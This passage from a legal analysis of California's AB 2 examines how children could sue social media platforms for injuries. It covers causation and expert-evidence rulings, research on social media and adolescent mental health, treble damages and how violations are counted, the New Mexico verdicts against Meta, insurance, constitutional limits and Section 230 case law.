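Suppose a boy dies two days after attempting a challenge. His hospital care cost $80,000, and a jury values his pain at $120,000. AB 2 would raise the estate's award from $200,000 to $600,000, or to as much as $1 million if the court counted enough violations. If the jury also awarded his parents $4 million for the loss of his companionship, AB 2 would not increase that sum. If he had instead survived with brain damage and needed $6 million of care, AB 2 would have raised that part of his award to $18 million. The law can therefore add far more when a child survives with a severe injury than when a child dies.

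AB 2 may not cover wrongful death damages, because it refers to "the child's actual damages" and California law treats wrongful death damages as belonging to the parents. That would be odd for a law whose findings mention child deaths, and the parents could argue that the Legislature meant to make companies pay more for such deaths. A company might even argue that medical bills the parents paid are the parents' loss, not the child's.

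The 2030 deadline in the table comes from a temporary rule. California long barred estates from recovering damages for a dead person's pain and suffering, and lawmakers now allow it only in suits filed before 2030. Unless they extend the rule again, the damages that can be tripled will be even smaller for an estate that sues during AB 2's last five years.

### The substantial factor test

California's standard jury instruction, CACI No. 430, defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. In most cases, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

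The state Supreme Court chose this wording over an older one in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), a case about a 12-year-old who drowned at a lake while another family was looking after him. The jury found that the couple had been negligent but that their negligence was not the "proximate cause" of his death. The court thought the phrase had probably misled jurors into looking for the last or nearest cause.

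The current wording helps families because depression rarely has a single cause. Lawyers analyzing the K.G.M. verdict for Thomson Reuters (2026) observed that this rule, which let K.G.M. win despite the other troubles in her life, is easy to overlook.

On the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), jurors in K.G.M.'s case had to decide whether Meta's negligence was a substantial factor in causing "harm to K.G.M.", but they did not have to name an illness or a feature. The question about YouTube was just as general.

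### Whether a platform can cause such injuries

Lawyers divide causation into two steps. General causation is whether something can cause a type of injury, and specific causation is whether it did so in a particular person. In the social media cases, general causation has depended mostly on expert witnesses.

Under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), a California judge must exclude an expert opinion that is speculative, relies on the wrong kind of material, or is not supported by the material it relies on. The judge may not choose between competing experts or settle a scientific controversy.

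In *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), a man blamed diesel exhaust for the lymphoma that killed his father, a railway worker. The trial judge excluded his experts because no study had linked that cancer to exhaust, but an appeals court reversed. The court reasoned that studies of disease in groups of people can show only that two things occur together, and that experts may use their judgment to decide whether one causes the other. In *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023), an expert concluded from a single clinical trial that a diabetes drug caused heart failure. The researchers who ran the trial had warned that the result might be a false positive, and the expert had not considered other human studies that found no link. The appeals court upheld the decision to exclude him.

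Judge Kuhl applied these cases in a September 2025 ruling (Los Angeles Superior Court, 2025). Gary Goldfield, one of the families' experts, had reviewed five years of meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. He then applied the Bradford Hill criteria, nine considerations that help researchers judge whether an association is causal. The criteria include how strong and consistent the association is, whether the exposure came first, and whether more exposure brings more harm. Goldfield concluded that the platforms cause or contribute to mental health problems in young people.

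The companies objected that he had lumped together different illnesses and different platforms, and had left out a contrary report by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. Judge Kuhl let him testify anyway. He had read the report and disagreed with it, and the companies could question him about it in front of the jury. She excluded only his opinion on what the companies knew or should have known.

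Kara Bagot, a child and adolescent psychiatrist, faced a harder objection, that she could not name a study in which two groups saw the same posts and videos but used different features. This matters because the companies can be liable for their features but not for what other people post. Judge Kuhl answered that many studies had found harm regardless of content, which tends to suggest that the design is responsible. But a study that records only hours of use averages over everything the teenagers saw, so it cannot separate the effect of an endless feed from the effect of the videos in it.

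The companies also pointed out that the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, the standard American reference, doesn't include social media addiction. Judge Kuhl did not think this was enough to exclude an expert who believes the condition exists. She allowed ten of the eleven proposed experts to testify, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial*.

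In the federal cases, Judge Gonzalez Rogers also admitted much of the families' expert evidence, and three defense lawyers criticized her in Hollingsworth LLP's *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (2026) for leaving questions of reliability to the jury. She was stricter with some of the companies' evidence, barring three opinions from two defense experts before the first school district trial, according to the Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026). The ruling would have kept those experts from telling jurors that social media isn't harmful to children, but the district settled before trial.

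These rulings decide who may speak to a jury. They do not mean that either judge thought the families' experts were right.

### What the research has found

Michigan Public reported that the companies at the K.G.M. trial insisted there was no scientific proof that social media causes mental health problems. Opponents of AB 2 made a similar argument to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The trade group Chamber of Progress cited a 2023 statement by the American Psychological Association that social media use "is not inherently beneficial or harmful to young people", and the National Academies report from the same year, which it said found no evidence of widespread harm.

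According to the companies' own quotation in court, the report concluded more narrowly that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescent health "at the population level". That conclusion does not rule out harm to some adolescents. The Surgeon General reviewed much the same research in 2023 and found "ample indicators" of a profound risk to young people, but also called for more study.

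Surveys since then have mostly found weak associations. *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, a 2026 study of 365 adolescents with an average age of about 13, found more anxiety and depression among those who had ever used social media. But whether they had ever used it explained only 3.4 percent of the variation in anxiety scores and 1.4 percent in depression scores. The age at which they started explained slightly more, 5.1 percent for anxiety and 3.2 percent for depression.

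Surveys like this one cannot show which came first, but studies that follow the same children over time are better suited to that question. A 2026 review, *Navigating the Algorithm*, describes one such study of 2,350 adolescents, in which more than three hours of daily use was associated with increasing symptoms of depression and anxiety. Shorter sleep and trouble falling asleep explained part of the link. The reviewers cautioned that the link may run both ways, because teenagers who can't sleep may pick up their phones.

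Experiments give better evidence of cause. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined ten randomized trials with 1,491 participants, in which some people cut back on social media or gave it up. Their depression symptoms fell by 0.25 standard deviations relative to the others (a standard deviation measures how much scores vary between people), though the true figure could plausibly be from 0.10 to 0.41. An effect of 0.25 means that the average person who cut back ended up with milder symptoms than about 60 percent of those who did not.

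The largest experiment, Hunt Allcott and colleagues' *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), found a much smaller effect. It covered about 35,000 adult users before the 2020 US election. People who deactivated Facebook for six weeks scored 0.06 standard deviations better on a measure of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who deactivated it for one week. The improvement for Instagram was 0.04 standard deviations and seemed to come mainly from women under 25.

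*Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* (Calvert, Cipriani and colleagues, 2025) reported bigger changes in a study of 373 young adults. After a week off social media, symptoms of depression fell by 24.8 percent, anxiety by 16.1 percent and insomnia by 14.5 percent. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to take the break, so some of the improvement may have come from expecting to feel better. Randomized trials have a milder version of this problem, because participants still know whether they have given up social media.

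There is less evidence on teenagers. *Adolescent social media use and its association with mental health*, a 2026 study of 8,466 pupils aged 12 to 15 in Bradford, England, reported that there were still no meaningful estimates of how much cutting back would help this age group.

**Company research** has given families some of their most striking evidence. In an internal Meta survey disclosed in a suit by the states, 27.4 percent of girls and 14.6 percent of boys aged 13 to 15 said that other people's posts on Instagram had made them feel worse about themselves in the previous week. In research that Haugen leaked, 13 percent of British and 6 percent of American teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts traced them to Instagram, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024). These figures are based on teenagers' own accounts, and people can be wrong about why they feel bad.

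Meta also ran its own deactivation study. According to a filing made public in the federal cases in November 2025, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and said its method was flawed. The result adds little to the science because it fits the outside experiments, but a jury may care that Meta had seen it.

Together, the experiments make it likely that cutting back on social media helps the average user a little. They do not show that a particular feature made a particular child ill. They also mostly measure symptoms over a few weeks, while the lawsuits concern years of use in childhood. Companies are in the best position to supply the missing evidence, since they can show different versions of a feature to random groups of users.

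### From an average to one child

A small average effect can include serious injuries to a few people. Imagine 1,000 teenagers who use an app that makes 30 of them much worse, by two standard deviations each, and has no effect on the other 970. The average effect is 0.06 standard deviations, about the size of the Facebook result. The average would be the same if all 1,000 had become worse by 0.06, but nobody would have an injury serious enough to sue over. Benefits to some teenagers can also offset harm to others in the average.

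Social media may affect some users more than others. *Causal effects of social media use on self-esteem, mindfulness, sleep*, a 2025 experiment, recruited only people who used social media for at least two hours a day, because earlier studies had found that well-being changes mainly in heavy users.

A modest risk to each person can also add up to many cases across a country. *Impact of excessive social media use on adolescent depression*, a 2025 study, simulated the lives of 18.6 million French people born between 1990 and 2012. It attributed 590,000 additional cases of depression to excessive use, or about three for every 100 people. Because the results depend on assumptions about cause and effect, they are better evidence of how many people could be affected than of whether social media causes depression.

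But evidence that an app raises the risk of illness across a population doesn't prove that it harmed a particular child. Suppose that 10 of every 100 light users become depressed, compared with 15 of every 100 heavy users, and that the app causes the whole difference, or 5 of the 15 cases. On those numbers alone, a depressed heavy user probably became ill for other reasons. If the figure for heavy users were 25, the app would account for 15 of the 25 cases and would probably be the cause of a given heavy user's depression. A child's own history can greatly raise or lower that probability. The substantial factor test also lets a family win if the app made an illness worse without being its main cause.

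### Whether it injured this child

Families need evidence about their own child, such as medical records, usage logs and a timeline of events. A girl has a much stronger case if she was healthy until she joined an app, got worse as she used it more and improved when her parents deleted it than if her depression began two years before she joined.

K.G.M. testified that infinite scroll had harmed her, that autoplay had contributed to her addiction, and that social media had contributed to her anxiety and depression. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's November 2025 ruling, Judge Kuhl decided that this testimony, along with Bagot's opinion on what such features can do, was enough for a trial. She agreed with Google that causation was "undeniably complex" but left it to the jury. After the verdict, she found the evidence about Instagram's design sufficient, according to *Court Denies Meta and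 Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from the Social Media Victims Law Center, a law firm that represents K.G.M.

Companies will look for other causes of a child's harm, which will likely be painful for families. *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Judge Kuhl refused to exclude evidence of alternative causes such as sexual assault. California law holds defendants responsible for harming an unusually vulnerable child even if a healthier child would not have been hurt. If the child was already ill, defendants owe damages only for making the illness worse.

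**Expert testimony about the individual child** may not always be necessary, because California juries can award damages for emotional distress without it. In October 2025 a lawyer for the companies argued that only an expert can identify the medical cause of a physical injury. Judge Kuhl asked whether the line between cases that need an expert and cases that don't should depend on whether a distressed person had gone to a doctor. If courts let families prove ordinary distress through testimony from the child, parents and teachers, suits under AB 2 will be cheaper to bring, though a claim that an eating disorder damaged a child's heart would still need a doctor's testimony.

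Jurors also have to separate harm caused by design from harm caused by content. In the K.G.M. trial, they could not hold a company liable for allowing or recommending other people's posts, according to AEI's *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling*, a commentary from a conservative think tank. Judge Kuhl had compared this task to deciding how much of a woman's depression came from being wrongly fired when she was also going through a divorce. The comparison is fair, but design and content are harder to separate than a firing and a divorce, which are distinct events. A girl who scrolls through pictures of very thin models until 2 a.m. experiences the feed and the pictures together.

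Another person's actions can break the link between the company and the injury. Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California limited the school districts' claims partly because some of their losses depended on actions by third parties that the companies could not have foreseen. California courts generally hold that an action does not break the link if the defendant should have foreseen it. In the earlier example of the boy and the fake painkiller, the dealer's sale would therefore not excuse the company if it knew that dealers were using its friend suggestions to find teenagers. The boy's decision to take the pill would probably reduce his award without defeating his claim.

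Families will find it harder to prove cause when a child dies by suicide. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that someone whose negligence leads to a suicide is liable if the negligence caused a mental condition that left the victim unable to resist the impulse. If the victim understood the act and could have controlled it, the suicide is an independent cause, and the negligent party is not responsible for the death. A company would cite this case against the family of a teenager who had planned a suicide for weeks. The family would need a psychiatrist to explain how an illness can take away a teenager's control even when the planning looks deliberate. A psychiatrist who had not treated the teenager would have to reach that opinion without having met them.

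## How much would a company have to pay?

AB 2's formula depends on the child's actual damages and the number of violations. Juries regularly put a value on injuries, but no court has decided what counts as a violation. The definition hardly matters for a badly injured child, but for a child with a mild injury it could change the amount from a few thousand dollars to $1 million.

### The two sums

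Under AB 2, a liable company owes the larger of two sums: $5,000 per violation, up to $1 million per child, or three times the child's actual damages, with no limit. If a jury finds 30 violations, for example, the first sum is $150,000, so the company owes three times the actual damages only if those damages are above $50,000. The first sum reaches its limit at 200 violations. Once actual damages exceed about $333,333, the second sum is always larger, and the number of violations no longer affects what the company owes.

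The table compares three children. The first lost sleep for several months and recovered. The second needed a year of therapy and had to repeat a grade. The third has an injury valued at $3 million, the amount the Los Angeles jury awarded K.G.M. as compensation.

| Injury | Actual damages | Violations | $5,000 per violation | Three times actual damages | The company owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
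| Lost sleep | $6,000 | 60 | $300,000 | $18,000 | $300,000 |
| Therapy and a repeated grade | $150,000 | 60 | $300,000 | $450,000 | $450,000 |
| An injury like K.G.M.'s | $3 million | Any number | At most $1 million | $9 million | $9 million |

The first child would receive 50 times her loss, and the other two would each receive three times theirs. The third child would receive $9 million, well above the "up to $1 million per child" given in press reports. Only $3 million of the $6 million reported for K.G.M.'s verdict would be tripled, because the other half was punitive damages.

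The amount is harder to calculate when two companies injured the same child. The K.G.M. jury assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube. If each company owed three times its own share of the $3 million in damages, Meta would pay $6.3 million and YouTube $2.7 million. But subdivision (a) makes "a social media platform" liable for three times "the child's actual damages", so a family could argue that each company owes three times the whole loss, for a total of $18 million. A court would probably reject that argument, because it would give the child six times her loss.

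The $1 million limit applies "per child", but the provision covers what a single platform owes, so a child injured by two platforms could probably seek up to $1 million from each. Meta, which owns both Facebook and Instagram, might therefore owe up to $2 million for one child.

### What is a violation?

Suppose the app in the earlier example woke the 13-year-old with a dozen notifications a night on 80 school nights. Suppose also that a jury found the company careless in its use of autoplay and the endless feed, as well as the notifications, and that her actual damages were $60,000. Tripling those damages would give her $180,000. Whether the first sum would give her more depends on how the court counts violations.

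| Unit | Violations | $5,000 per violation | The company owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each injured child | 1 | $5,000 | $180,000 |
| Each careless feature | 3 | $15,000 | $180,000 |
| Each night | 80 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Each notification | 960 | $1 million (the limit) | $1 million |

If courts count violations by child or by feature, the first sum will rarely matter. For one violation, it exceeds three times the child's actual damages only if those damages are below $1,667, and few people would sue over a loss that small.

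The $1 million limit is the best evidence that the Legislature meant to count violations by a unit smaller than the child or the feature. Damages for one child would reach the limit only after 200 violations. That is impossible if each child counts as one violation, and hard to imagine if each careless feature does. Courts try to avoid readings that leave part of a statute without effect, so a company arguing for one violation per child would have to explain why lawmakers included the limit.

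But the company has a good argument against counting each notification as a violation. Under subdivision (a), a platform violates section 1714(a) "by causing injury to a child", so carelessness that injures nobody is not a violation. A notification that the girl slept through would not count. Her family might be able to show that she lost sleep on each of the 80 nights, but could hardly show that each of the 960 notifications injured her separately. The company would go further and argue that she suffered only one injury, severe anxiety, which built up over months.

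Counting separate harmful episodes, such as nights of lost sleep, seems to fit the law's wording best. It gives the limit some purpose and still ties each $5,000 to an injury. It works less well for an illness like depression, which does not come in episodes that a jury can count.

### How courts count under other California laws

California courts have not settled on one way to count violations for all statutes. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), the state accused a company of lying to customers while selling encyclopedias door to door. The California Supreme Court held that the number of violations depended on how many people heard the lies, not on how many lies each person heard. In *People v. Overstock.com* (2017), an appeals court upheld $6.8 million in penalties that a trial judge had based largely on the number of days an online store advertised misleading price comparisons.

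The state's disability access law has a more precise rule, written into the Civil Code. A customer in a wheelchair who meets four illegal barriers on one visit to a shop can collect statutory damages for only one occasion. AB 2 has no such rule. Applied to a platform, the rule would favor counting the times a child was harmed rather than the design faults behind each harm.

The closest match to AB 2 is the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a wiretapping law from the 1960s. It also gives an injured person the larger of $5,000 per violation or three times actual damages, but without AB 2's $1 million limit. In August 2025 a San Francisco jury found that Meta had broken this law by recording what women told Flo, a period-tracking app, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s Health Privacy Trial Loss Spotlights Power of Wiretapping* reported. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wants to Dodge Billions in Damages in Flo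 App Privacy Case* (2025) reported that the users' lawyers asked for $5,000 per class member. They might have tried to count each answer as a separate violation, since the app had asked its users several questions.

The class could include 1.6 million people, which would make the total $8 billion. At a hearing that September, Judge James Donato indicated that he favored the users' plan, but he did not rule (Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025)). Companies can cite the case as an example of counting by person under nearly the same wording. But a lawyer for one child has more reason to ask for multiple violations than lawyers for a large class, whose simple count already comes to billions.

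### New Mexico's two counts

Verdicts by two Santa Fe juries in 2026 show how much the choice of unit can matter. New Mexico had brought both cases against Meta under the state's Unfair Practices Act, which allows a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation.

The first case concerned the safety of children on Meta's platforms. In March the jury found 37,500 violations on a claim of unfair or deceptive practices and set the maximum penalty for each. MLex reported that the jury then made a similar finding on a second claim, of unconscionable practices, which doubled the fine. The total came to 75,000 violations and $375 million.

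The figure of 37,500 children was an estimate. It is about one-quarter of New Mexico's teenagers, according to KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026). One juror, Linda Payton, told reporters that the jury had compromised on how many teenagers Meta had affected, but she thought each child was worth the maximum (Newsday). According to Quartz, the state had asked for about $2 billion, based on 208,000 monthly teenage users, a number it said came from Meta. Multiplying 208,000 by $5,000 and by two claims gives $2.08 billion, so the state and the jury seem to have used the same method and disagreed only about how many teenagers to include.

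In a second phase, held without a jury over three weeks in May, the judge heard evidence that Meta had created a public nuisance, according to the New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). In August he kept the $375 million and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million for treatment and prevention programs, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). The New Mexico Department of Justice put the total at $942 million. Meta had said after the verdict that it would appeal.

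The jury in the second case, which was about privacy and content moderation on Facebook, counted violations differently. In September it found that 26 public statements by the company and its executives were deceptive. It counted 2.1 million violations, roughly the state's population, for each of the 11 statements in major news outlets, and 1,386,648, an estimate of the number of Facebook users in the state, for each of the 15 that Facebook made through its own channels. Hendrix (2026), in *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta*, gives the total as 43,899,720 violations.

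The first jury therefore counted each affected teenager twice, once for each claim, while the second in effect counted each Facebook user 26 times. At $5,000 per violation, the second jury's total was almost $219.5 billion, more than Meta's revenue for 2025. On 21 October Judge Francis Mathew found that the maximum was justified but cut the total to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation (Hendricks 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). Meta had asked for no more than $3.45 billion. It could still get the number of violations reduced on appeal (Schuettler 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*).

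Neither count applies directly to AB 2. The state sued over everyone at once and did not have to prove that each person was injured. In a suit under AB 2, a jury would consider one child, and the first jury's method would usually give a count of one violation.

California judges would also have less discretion to reduce the total. New Mexico's penalty is up to $5,000, so Judge Mathew could choose a lower figure. AB 2 fixes the amount at $5,000, so a judge could lower the total only by finding fewer violations or holding the award unconstitutional.

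### Are ordinary damages paid on top?

A child with $150,000 in actual damages would receive $450,000 if trebling replaces the ordinary award, and $600,000 if it comes on top.

Families can point to subdivision (d), which makes AB 2's remedies "cumulative" to those under other law, and to California Legislature staff's June 2026 analysis for the Senate Judiciary Committee, which described the new remedy in the same way. Assembly staff had called platforms "additionally liable" for the two sums in April 2025 (California Legislature), but Lowenthal removed the phrase "in addition to any other remedy" from the bill just afterward.

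The company's reading is simpler. A statute that grants treble damages usually entitles the person to three times the loss in total, including the ordinary award. In a 2023 case, the California Supreme Court described treble damages as actual damages "multiplied by three". Courts also dislike letting a person recover twice for the same loss, and the missing phrase makes the family's argument harder. On balance, $450,000 looks more likely than $600,000.

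The same argument will arise over the $5,000 sums, but less money depends on it. The child who lost sleep would receive either $300,000 or $306,000.

### Can a child also receive punitive damages?

Subdivision (d) does not stop a child from seeking punitive damages, but she may not be able to keep both those and a trebled award. California courts try to avoid punishing a defendant twice for the same wrong. An appeals court applied that principle to treble and punitive damages in *Marshall v. Brown* (1983). In *Troensegaard v. Silvercrest Industries* (1985), another appeals court made the buyer of a defective mobile home choose between punitive damages and a civil penalty under a consumer warranty law.

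Much therefore depends on whether AB 2's damages are a punishment. The leading case is *Los Angeles Unified School District v. Superior Court* (Guerrero, 2023). A student alleged that a school employee had sexually assaulted her, and that the district had earlier covered up his relationship with another student and moved him to her school. A state law allows up to three times the actual damages when an assault results from a cover-up. But public bodies in California do not have to pay damages whose main purpose is to punish, and Chief Justice Guerrero, writing for all seven justices, held that this was the main purpose of the extra damages.

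Social media companies have no such immunity, but the court's method could apply to them. Guerrero treated trebling as significant evidence of punishment, though not as conclusive, and listed other considerations that may help a court decide. They give a mixed answer for AB 2:

- **Full compensation.** Trebling gives a child far more than the loss, which suggests punishment.
- **Blame.** The cover-up law punishes "morally culpable" behavior, whereas AB 2 requires only negligence, which suggests that its main purpose is something else.
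- **Discretion.** Under the cover-up law, a jury can choose any amount up to three times the damages, much as it does with punitive damages. AB 2 leaves a jury no such choice.
- **Losses that are hard to measure.** The $5,000 sums may compensate for injuries such as lost sleep, which are difficult to price. Trebling cannot serve that purpose, because it starts from a price the jury has already set.

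The Legislature's findings favor the companies. They describe the sums as "heightened damages" meant to prevent injuries, and the court has long regarded deterrence as the essence of punitive damages. A family could reply that trebling makes up for the share of an award that goes to lawyers, and the court accepted a similar argument about a different rule in 1970. But Guerrero pointed out that people can imagine some such purpose for any award, including ordinary punitive damages.

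A court could also decide that the sums are punitive for one purpose but not another. A footnote in Guerrero expressly leaves this possibility open. AB 2's trebling might then be punitive enough to rule out additional punitive damages, but not enough to require proof of malice.

If a child has to choose between triple damages and actual plus punitive damages, the second option is worth more only when the punitive damages are more than twice the actual damages. K.G.M. was awarded $3 million of each, so a plaintiff in her position would take the $9 million in triple damages and give up the $3 million in punitive damages. If a court allowed both, she would receive $12 million. If it also added the $3 million in actual damages, she would receive $15 million.

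### What if the child was partly at fault?

California reduces a negligence award by the injured person's share of the blame. Jurors judge a child against a reasonably careful child of the same age, and the law treats children under 5 as incapable of negligence. Jurors might find a 16-year-old 25 percent at fault for turning off every time limit his parents had set, which would reduce his award by 25 percent.

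The award is the same whether a court trebles the damages before or after this reduction. If the boy's actual damages are $400,000, he receives $900,000 whether the court trebles them to $1.2 million and then takes off a quarter, or takes off a quarter first and trebles the remaining $300,000.

AB 2 does not mention shared fault, but there is good reason to think that a court should still reduce the law's sums to account for it. AB 2 applies only to violations of section 1714(a), which makes an exception for harm that people bring on themselves.

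The order does matter for the $5,000 sums, because of the $1 million limit. Suppose a jury finds that the platform committed 400 violations against the same boy, which comes to $2 million. If the court takes off a quarter and then applies the limit, he gets $1 million, which is more than the $900,000 from trebling. If it applies the limit first and then takes off a quarter, the fixed sum falls to $750,000, so he gets the $900,000 instead.

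**Parents' fault** could also reduce what a company pays. Under Proposition 51, a 1986 ballot measure, each defendant pays only its own share of damages for pain, distress and similar losses. In *DaFonte v. Up-Right* (1992), a grape-harvesting machine had injured a 15-year-old worker. The California Supreme Court ruled that the machine's manufacturer did not have to cover the employer's share of those losses, even though the boy could not sue his employer for it. Platforms will likely ask juries to assign a share to parents who gave a young child a phone and never checked it. If "the child's actual damages" means only the platform's share, each dollar that jurors assign to the parents would reduce the child's award by three dollars.

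**Settlements with other companies** could matter even more, since most of the companies have been settling. In California, one defendant's settlement generally reduces what the others owe for financial losses such as medical bills. Suppose a child has $1 million in such losses and settles with one company for $500,000. The remaining company would owe $1.5 million if the court subtracted the settlement before tripling the damages, or $2.5 million if it subtracted the settlement afterward. Federal courts subtract it afterward in antitrust cases, partly because the other method would discourage plaintiffs from settling. California courts might do the same, but they have no ruling under AB 2 to follow.

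### Would insurance pay?

Section 533 of California's Insurance Code bars insurers from covering a willful act but lets them cover negligence. A platform's insurance could therefore pay for the ordinary damages in a negligence case, if the policy covers this kind of injury.

Insurance coverage for the added money is more doubtful. California does not let companies insure against punitive damages, because insurance would spare them the punishment. In *PPG Industries v. Transamerica Insurance* (1999), an insurer rejected a chance to settle a case within the policy limits, and a jury then awarded punitive damages against its customer. The state Supreme Court refused to make the insurer pay them, even assuming that the insurer had been unreasonable in refusing to settle.

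If courts treat trebling as punishment for insurance purposes, the insurer might owe $3 million of a $9 million award and the platform the other $6 million. A platform could argue that the rule against insuring punishment concerns deliberate or malicious conduct, and that AB 2 requires proof of neither. Many business policies avoid this dispute by explicitly excluding multiplied damages and statutory penalties.

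These payments would have little effect on a company the size of Meta, but a single uninsured award of several million dollars would be a serious loss for a platform with $120 million in revenue.

### When is an award too large?

In New Mexico, Meta argued that a massive penalty would violate the state and federal bans on excessive fines. Meta would have trouble using the federal ban against a child's award under AB 2, because the US Supreme Court held in *Browning-Ferris v. Kelco Disposal* (1989) that the ban does not limit punitive damages in a suit between private parties when the government has no share in the money.

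The company would have to rely on due process, which also limits what a state can make a defendant pay. The US Supreme Court wrote in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be acceptable, and trebling is far below that ratio.

The $5,000 sums could total far more than ten times the loss, as they did for the child who lost sleep. But courts have been more tolerant of amounts that a legislature set in advance, because the defendant had notice of them. In *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919), a railway overcharged two passengers by 66 cents each, and the US Supreme Court upheld a penalty of $75 for each, more than 100 times the overcharge. The court said it would intervene only if a penalty was wholly out of proportion to the offense.

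California's own leading case is less favorable to families. In *Hale v. Morgan* (1978), a landlord cut off the utilities of a tenant in a mobile home park. A statute fixed the penalty at $100 a day, and by trial it had reached $17,300. The state Supreme Court found that amount unconstitutional on the facts of the case. It objected that the penalty was mandatory and could grow without limit, and that a judge could not consider how badly the landlord had behaved or what he could afford.

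AB 2's $5,000 per violation is also mandatory, but the $1 million limit answers the second objection, and the revenue threshold exempts small businesses. A company would be most likely to succeed in challenging an award near the limit for a slight injury. If a jury found 200 violations and only $6,000 in actual damages, the child would receive $1 million, about 167 times her loss, for conduct that was merely careless.

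Large numbers of claims may strengthen the companies' argument. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a marketing company made more than 1.8 million illegal automated calls, which at $500 each came to $925 million. A federal appeals court held that a total can be unconstitutional even if the amount for each call is not, and sent the case back for the trial judge to consider whether this total was. But that was a class action, and a court may be unwilling to add together the awards of children who sue separately under AB 2.

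### What the child would keep

AB 2 does not make a losing company pay the child's lawyers, so their fee comes out of the child's award. Lawyers in injury cases usually charge a percentage of the award, and a judge has to approve the fee when the client is a child. At 40 percent, the child who lost sleep would keep $180,000 of her $300,000, minus the cost of expert witnesses.

That assumes the jury counted 60 violations. If the court allowed only one, she would win $18,000 from trebling, and her lawyers' share would be $7,200. An expert on sleep or app design could cost more than that, so few lawyers would take her case.

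## Can federal law or the Constitution block it?

Federal law is unlikely to block AB 2 as a whole, but it could defeat many of the claims that families bring under it. The companies' two main defenses are Section 230, the 1996 law that limits liability for what other people post, and the First Amendment. Both protect publishing far more than app design, but publishing and design are hard to separate on a service whose main business is choosing which posts to show.

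### What Section 230 protects

In 1995 a New York judge ruled that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a defamatory message that an unknown user had posted on one of its boards. The judge held Prodigy to the rule for publishers because it screened posts to keep the service suitable for families. That rule is stricter than the one for bookstores, which are liable for a libel in a book they sell only if they knew or had reason to know about it. A service that screened nothing would therefore have been safer. Congress passed Section 230 in response to the ruling, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff. Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided, and a separate clause overrides state laws that conflict with this rule.

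The wording comes from defamation law, but courts soon applied it much more widely. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user posted fake advertisements for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the Oklahoma City bombing and told readers to call Ken Zeran at home. Zeran received death threats and repeatedly asked AOL to remove the messages, but more kept appearing. He sued AOL for negligence, and a federal appeals court in Virginia ruled that Section 230 barred the suit because deciding whether to remove a message is part of a publisher's job.

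A family therefore can't avoid Section 230 just by calling its claim negligence. The California Supreme Court adopted the same broad reading in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), and a California appeals court applied Section 230 to claims by injured children in *Doe II v. MySpace* (2009). Men had sexually assaulted girls they met through the site, and the girls argued that MySpace should have checked ages and made minors' profiles private by default. The court decided that they were really trying to hold MySpace liable for what its users had said to each other. State trial judges, including those in Los Angeles, have to follow these decisions but not those of federal appeals courts, even on a federal law.

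### Liability for a company's own design

Families have had more success since *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the case about the young men who crashed while using Snapchat's speed filter. Their parents alleged that Snap knew the filter encouraged dangerous driving. A trial judge dismissed the suit, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, revived it. The court reasoned that the parents' claim rested on a manufacturer's duty to design a reasonably safe product, which Snap could have met without changing or removing anything its users posted.

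Courts in the Ninth Circuit now examine each claim separately, and Section 230 bars a claim if the company would have to monitor other people's posts to meet the alleged duty. Weak parental controls are therefore a fairly safe basis for a suit, but failure to delete a dangerous video is not. Feeds, notifications and friend suggestions are harder to classify because the company wrote the software but other people supplied the content it shows.

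The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, went further than *Lemmon* in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). Nylah Anderson's mother sued TikTok for recommending the Blackout Challenge video. The court held that Section 230 did not protect the recommendation because it was TikTok's own expression, distinct from the video. The Senate committee's staff mistakenly attributed the decision to the Ninth Circuit, an error that makes the case law look more favorable to California families than it is.

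The Ninth Circuit had taken nearly the opposite view in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group* (2019). Wesley Greer had asked on a website where he could buy heroin, and the site emailed him when a dealer replied. The heroin he bought contained fentanyl and killed him. The court held that Section 230 protected the site's recommendations and notifications because they were tools for passing on what users wrote.

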